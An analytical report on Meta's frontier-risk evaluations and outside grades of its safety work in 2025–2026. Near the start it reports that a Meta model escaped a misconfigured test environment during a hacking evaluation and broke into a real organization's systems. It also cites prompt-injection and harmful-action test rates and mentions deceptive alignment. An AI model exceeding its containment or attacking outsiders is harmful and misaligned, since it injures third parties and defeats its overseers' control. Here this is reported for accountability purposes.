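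Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) is the best evidence of progress from one version to the next. It reports that the rate of harmful actions in the test of agents under pressure fell from 47.7% to 1.1%, and that the success rate of hidden instructions in one test of AI agents fell from 11.9% to 0.7%. Meta also added adaptive attacks to its tests of cyber safeguards. The new model completed only 0.5% of its attempts at multi-stage attacks, but Meta could no longer rule out a high cyber risk before mitigations, so it added safeguards.

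The chemical and biological part was less detailed. Meta referred readers to the April report for its tests of the obstacles attackers face. In April it had also postponed a full assessment of entirely new biological weapons until a later deployment required one. Muse Spark 1.1 seems to meet that condition, because Meta offered it to outside developers, who could connect it to biology software. But in its summary, Meta confirmed the high rating only for the other two chemical and biological outcomes.

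### A test that harmed an outsider

On 5 August 2026, Meta disclosed that Muse Spark 1.1 had reached the internet during a hacking test and broken into a real organization's systems. The AI Incident Database's *Muse Spark 1.1* describes this as an evaluation that Meta ran with Irregular in a misconfigured environment. In a letter to Mark Zuckerberg, Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester (2026) questioned Meta's containment, its detection of unusual activity and its rules for reducing safeguards during tests.

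Good elicitation often means removing safeguards, so a company that tests its models more rigorously also needs better containment. The incident suggests that Meta's containment had not kept up with its testing. It also suggests caution about low test scores, since the model almost never completed a multi-stage attack in testing but still compromised a real target, though perhaps an easy one. Meta's framework calls for a prompt update to the preparedness report if a major incident materially changes the risk assessment, and this incident seems serious enough for Meta to consider an update.

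### Tools that Meta shared

Meta has released several security tools that other developers can use, which is the kind of contribution to science that Commitment V asks for. The four best known do different jobs:

- **CyberSecEval**, first released in 2023, is a set of tests for insecure code, help with cyberattacks and related risks.
- **LlamaFirewall** (2025) is protective software that looks for hidden instructions, unsafe code and signs that an AI agent has departed from its task.
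- **AutoPatchBench** (2025) tests whether AI can repair security flaws.
- **CyberSOCEval** (2025), which Meta built with the security company CrowdStrike, tests how well AI helps defenders analyse malware and threat reports.

These are useful contributions, but all four concern security, and only CyberSecEval deals directly with how dangerous a model might be. But Meta used CyberSecEval on Muse Spark mainly to check whether the model writes insecure code, which is not one of the framework's catastrophic outcomes. Meta acknowledged that those tests cover only short pieces of code from a single exchange. It relied largely on other groups' tests for the cyber risk rating. Meta's most relevant new tests, on the obstacles to chemical and biological attacks, remain private, which is sensible given their content but means other developers cannot use them.

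### Staff, money and computing power

There appears to be no public figure for what Meta spends on assessing severe risks. *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company spent billions of dollars on staff and equipment for its new AI lab, but that sum covers the whole lab.

Meta has only partly kept its promise to describe the time and resources spent on evaluations. The Muse Spark report gives time limits, computing hardware and the number of runs for many tests. For example, Meta completed four runs of the machine-learning contests instead of the planned ten because of infrastructure problems. The report names the teams responsible and several outside partners, but does not appear to give their size, hours or cost. Meta was also one of five companies that answered the Future of Life Institute's 2026 survey, which includes nine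 questions on safety practices, frameworks and teams.

Press reports from 2025 raise the possibility of cuts to frontier risk assessment but don't establish any. NPR reported in May that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its risk reviews, mostly for changes to products such as Instagram and WhatsApp. It also reported that Meta was considering automating AI safety reviews, though reviewing a product is different from testing whether a new model could help with weapons.

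In October, CNBC reported that Meta was cutting about 600 jobs in the division responsible for frontier AI but sparing the group that builds its most advanced models. Business Insider reported cuts in the company's risk organization the same month, as automated checks replaced some manual reviews. Neither report showed that people who test for severe risks had lost their jobs.

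## How did the Seoul Tracker and other outside graders judge Meta?

Outside graders have given Meta low marks. In February 2025 the Seoul Tracker listed Meta among the companies that had not fully met their promise. The Future of Life Institute has graded Meta four times, raising its grade from an F in December 2024 to a D+ in July 2026. All the graders rely on what companies publish or the questions they agree to answer, so they could judge Meta's rules and tests but not its spending.

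### The Seoul Tracker's grade in February 2025

The Midas Project campaigns against corner-cutting by technology companies. Its executive director, Tyler Johnston, launched the Seoul Tracker on 10 February 2025, the day the frameworks were due. He wrote on the forum LessWrong that he had graded the quality of each company's commitments as written and, where he had evidence, as carried out. The Midas Project's press release of 19 February also reported a simpler test of whether each company had publicly fulfilled every component of the Seoul promise. Neither the post nor the press release includes a scoring formula.

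The highest grade was Anthropic's B-, and six of the sixteen signatories got an F. Ten, including Meta, xAI and Mistral AI, failed to fulfil at least one component publicly, but their shortfalls varied widely. Meta had published a framework on time, whereas Mistral still had none in mid-2026. The Midas Project found vague and incomplete risk thresholds at every company. It cited OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as examples of companies that addressed dangers such as autonomous models and deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developer's aims. Meta's first framework dealt only with misuse, which may have lowered its grade, but the press release does not explain individual grades.

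Meta's letter grade is unconfirmed. The press release gives only Anthropic's and refers readers to the tracker's website for the rest, and Johnston's announcement gives none. Meta's grade cannot be inferred from the totals, because ten companies missed a component but only six got an F. Neither text mentions a separate mark for Commitment V.

It is also unconfirmed whether the Midas Project revised Meta's grade after Llama 4's release in April 2025 or after the new framework a year later. Johnston planned to update the tracker as companies released or changed their policies. Under that plan, a rewritten framework would prompt a new grade, but the release of a model with hardly any published test results, such as Llama 4, might not.

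Johnston asked readers not to take the grades too seriously, calling them "one opinionated take". He noted that many people expected companies to compete to have the best safety rules, or governments to turn the best rules into law. He saw little urgency or rigour, and thought the policies differed mostly in how vague they were.

The tracker's early date probably limits the usefulness of its grade more than Johnston's opinions do. Meta's framework was seven days old when the tracker appeared, and the company had not yet released a major model under it. A careful reader could already judge whether the thresholds were clear and whether anything was missing, but not whether Meta was continuing to improve its tests and safeguards.

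### Four grades from the Future of Life Institute

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index is more useful here because the institute has regraded many of the same companies roughly every six months. Tom's Guide's *Meta gets an F in first AI safety scorecard* covered the first edition, which used 42 indicators of responsible conduct. The institute then gave Meta a D in July 2025 (1.06 points, fifth of seven companies), another D that December (1.10 points, sixth of eight), and a D+ in July 2026 (1.32 points, fourth of nine).

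Meta's gain is small on a scale where an A+ is worth 4.3 points, and nearly all of the gain since July 2025 came in the last edition. Its higher rank reflects its own improvement. xAI and Z.ai, which had been ahead of it, both lost points in 2026, but Meta would have come fourth even if they had kept their December scores.

Seven experts graded the companies for the July 2026 edition. They included the computer scientists Stuart Russell and David Krueger, and Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance initiative at Oxford. The Future of Life Institute's staff collected evidence on 37 indicators in six domains, using company documents, press reports, safety benchmarks and a survey. Experts graded the domains they knew about from A to F, against absolute standards rather than against other companies, and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the grades within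 each domain and then averaged the domains. It keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell how far the experts agreed about Meta.

This panel may be stricter than others. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several panellists share its concerns. Any such strictness is a reason to be cautious about how low the grades are, but it matters less for changes between the last two editions, because the panel stayed largely the same.

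Meta's grades changed as follows:

| Domain | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | D | D+ |
| Safety frameworks | D+ | C- |
| Governance and accountability | D | D+ |
| Information sharing | D- | D+ |
| Current harms | D+ | D- |
| Existential safety | F | F |
| Overall | D | D+ |

The overall grade is a poor measure of how well Meta kept Commitment V because much of it concerns other subjects. The current harms domain covers user privacy and the safety record of a company's products. One reviewer cited a $375 million jury finding against Meta over children's safety. In 2026 the institute also added two indicators to that domain, one on major incidents and one on military use, so Meta's lower grade may partly reflect the new criteria.

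Risk assessment and safety frameworks are the most relevant domains, and Meta rose one step in each. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute found that only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported substantive tests for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks. A year later the institute's panel placed Meta a step behind those three and credited it with more internal and external evaluations, but noted that Meta had not tested for manipulation.

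Meta's grade rose only one step, to a D+, which seems small given the difference between Llama 4's model card and the Muse Spark report. Anthropic and OpenAI both fell from a B to a C+ for risk assessment over the same period, so the panel may have expected more as models grew more capable. If so, a D+ in 2026 took more work than it would have in 2025, and Meta closed part of the gap with the leaders.

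Reviewers praised the "strong threat modeling" in Meta's framework but found its treatment of chemical and biological risks inadequate. The criticism is fair, since Meta set no cutoff score for those risks. The institute recommended measurable thresholds and an audit mechanism. It also listed as progress Meta's coverage of catastrophic risks in its bug bounties, which pay outsiders to find flaws.

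The index has one indicator for the Seoul commitments, among ten under information sharing, and it concerns whether companies developed safety frameworks. The index does not grade continuing investment separately. The institute did record one activity relevant to the duty to contribute to the science of AI risk. Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed an agreement through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The forum announced in February 2026 that its member firms had shared such information, but it did not say which company had shared what, so the announcement doesn't show how much Meta contributed.

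The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, so the D+ does not reflect the break-in during testing that Meta disclosed in August or the later models that seem to have come without a full report. It also leaves out the Muse Spark 1.1 evaluation report, which would probably have helped Meta's grade.

### Meta's claim that it had "substantially implemented" its framework

Meta rated its own implementation in the institute's survey, which went out on 20 April 2026, less than two weeks after the date of the new framework. Companies could choose from four descriptions of how far they had implemented their frameworks, from no published framework to full implementation. Meta chose the second highest, "Published & substantially implemented", which means most of the policies, processes and safeguards are fully operational.

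On the form, companies that chose this option were asked to name what was still missing and when it would be ready, but Meta listed nothing. Since Meta did not choose full implementation, something was presumably unfinished, but outsiders can't tell whether it was a minor procedure or an important safeguard.

Meta's claim and its low grades can both be accurate, because a company can faithfully carry out a weak framework. The answers are also a poor way to compare companies. Anthropic chose the same option as Meta, and Google DeepMind claimed full implementation. OpenAI reported only that implementation was in progress, yet it scored higher than Google DeepMind and Meta, both overall and on its framework. A cautious company may describe the same amount of work more modestly. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot independently verify companies' claims and has to assume official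 reports are truthful.

The survey also asked whether companies had a plan to keep artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most things people can, controllable, safe and beneficial. Meta said it did and linked to the Advanced AI Scaling Framework. The panel nonetheless gave Meta an F for existential safety, although reviewers were pleased that the company had begun to engage with frontier risks.

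### SaferAI and the Stanford index

SaferAI, a risk management nonprofit, grades only the frameworks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) describe its approach in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*. They used 65 weighted criteria to assess what twelve frameworks commit each company to do. The criteria fall into four dimensions: how a company identifies risks, how it analyses and evaluates them, how it treats them, and who is responsible for this work.

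In SaferAI's public ratings of July 2025, Meta scored 22%, behind Anthropic at 35% and OpenAI at 33%. SaferAI has since updated its ratings, so the 22% applies only to Meta's first framework. Like the Seoul Tracker's grade, the score mainly measures how much Meta had promised in writing.

The Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's indicators to grade companies' frameworks and drew on evidence SaferAI had collected, though the institute's own panel did the scoring. So if both groups find Meta's framework weak, that should count for somewhat less than two separate investigations reaching the same conclusion.

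The Foundation Model Transparency Index, from Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models, has a broader scope. It scores how much developers disclose about how they build their models, what the models can do and how people use them. Many of its 100 indicators have little to do with severe risks, such as the one on how a developer acquired its training data. For that indicator, Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report* quotes Meta's documentation for Llama 4, which describes a mix of public data, licensed data and information from Meta's own products.

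Meta scored 31 out of 100 on Stanford's index in December 2025, down from 60 in May 2024. The two scores are not strictly comparable, because Stanford had revised its indicators and changed some of the companies it scored. The average across companies also fell, from 58 to 40, but Meta's score fell much more, which is consistent with the thin documentation that came with Llama 4. The index was published before Muse Spark came out, so the score does not reflect Meta's fuller reporting in 2026.

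The Future of Life Institute's grades for Meta rose slightly during 2025. This is compatible with the Stanford score, because Meta wrote a safety framework that year but disclosed less about its models in general. The institute's grades for risk assessment are more relevant to Commitment V. The Stanford score matters mainly because outsiders cannot check a company's progress without disclosure.

### Why none of the grades measures spending

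The Midas Project, SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute all put Anthropic first in the ratings above, and none gave Meta a high mark. The Midas Project criticized vague thresholds across the industry in 2025, and the Future of Life Institute was still asking Meta for measurable ones in 2026. These grades reflect the quality of Meta's work and don't show how much it invested, because a company could spend a lot on poor tests or do good work with a small team.

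Outside graders struggle to judge this investment mainly because companies don't publish the figures. The Future of Life Institute says, for instance, that it cannot assess investment in protecting model weights from theft because companies rarely disclose it. The Stanford index covers the computing power used to build a model, but not the computing power used to check whether it is dangerous.

The institute came closest to measuring investment when it asked companies roughly how many full-time technical staff worked in their safety research teams. Meta named one team for preparedness, red teaming and alignment, and another for AI security, but gave no numbers. OpenAI and Anthropic also listed their teams without numbers. Only Z.ai, the Chinese developer formerly called Zhipu, gave a figure (ten or more people).

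Meta's silence on staffing is therefore normal for the industry and should not count heavily against it in a comparison with rivals.
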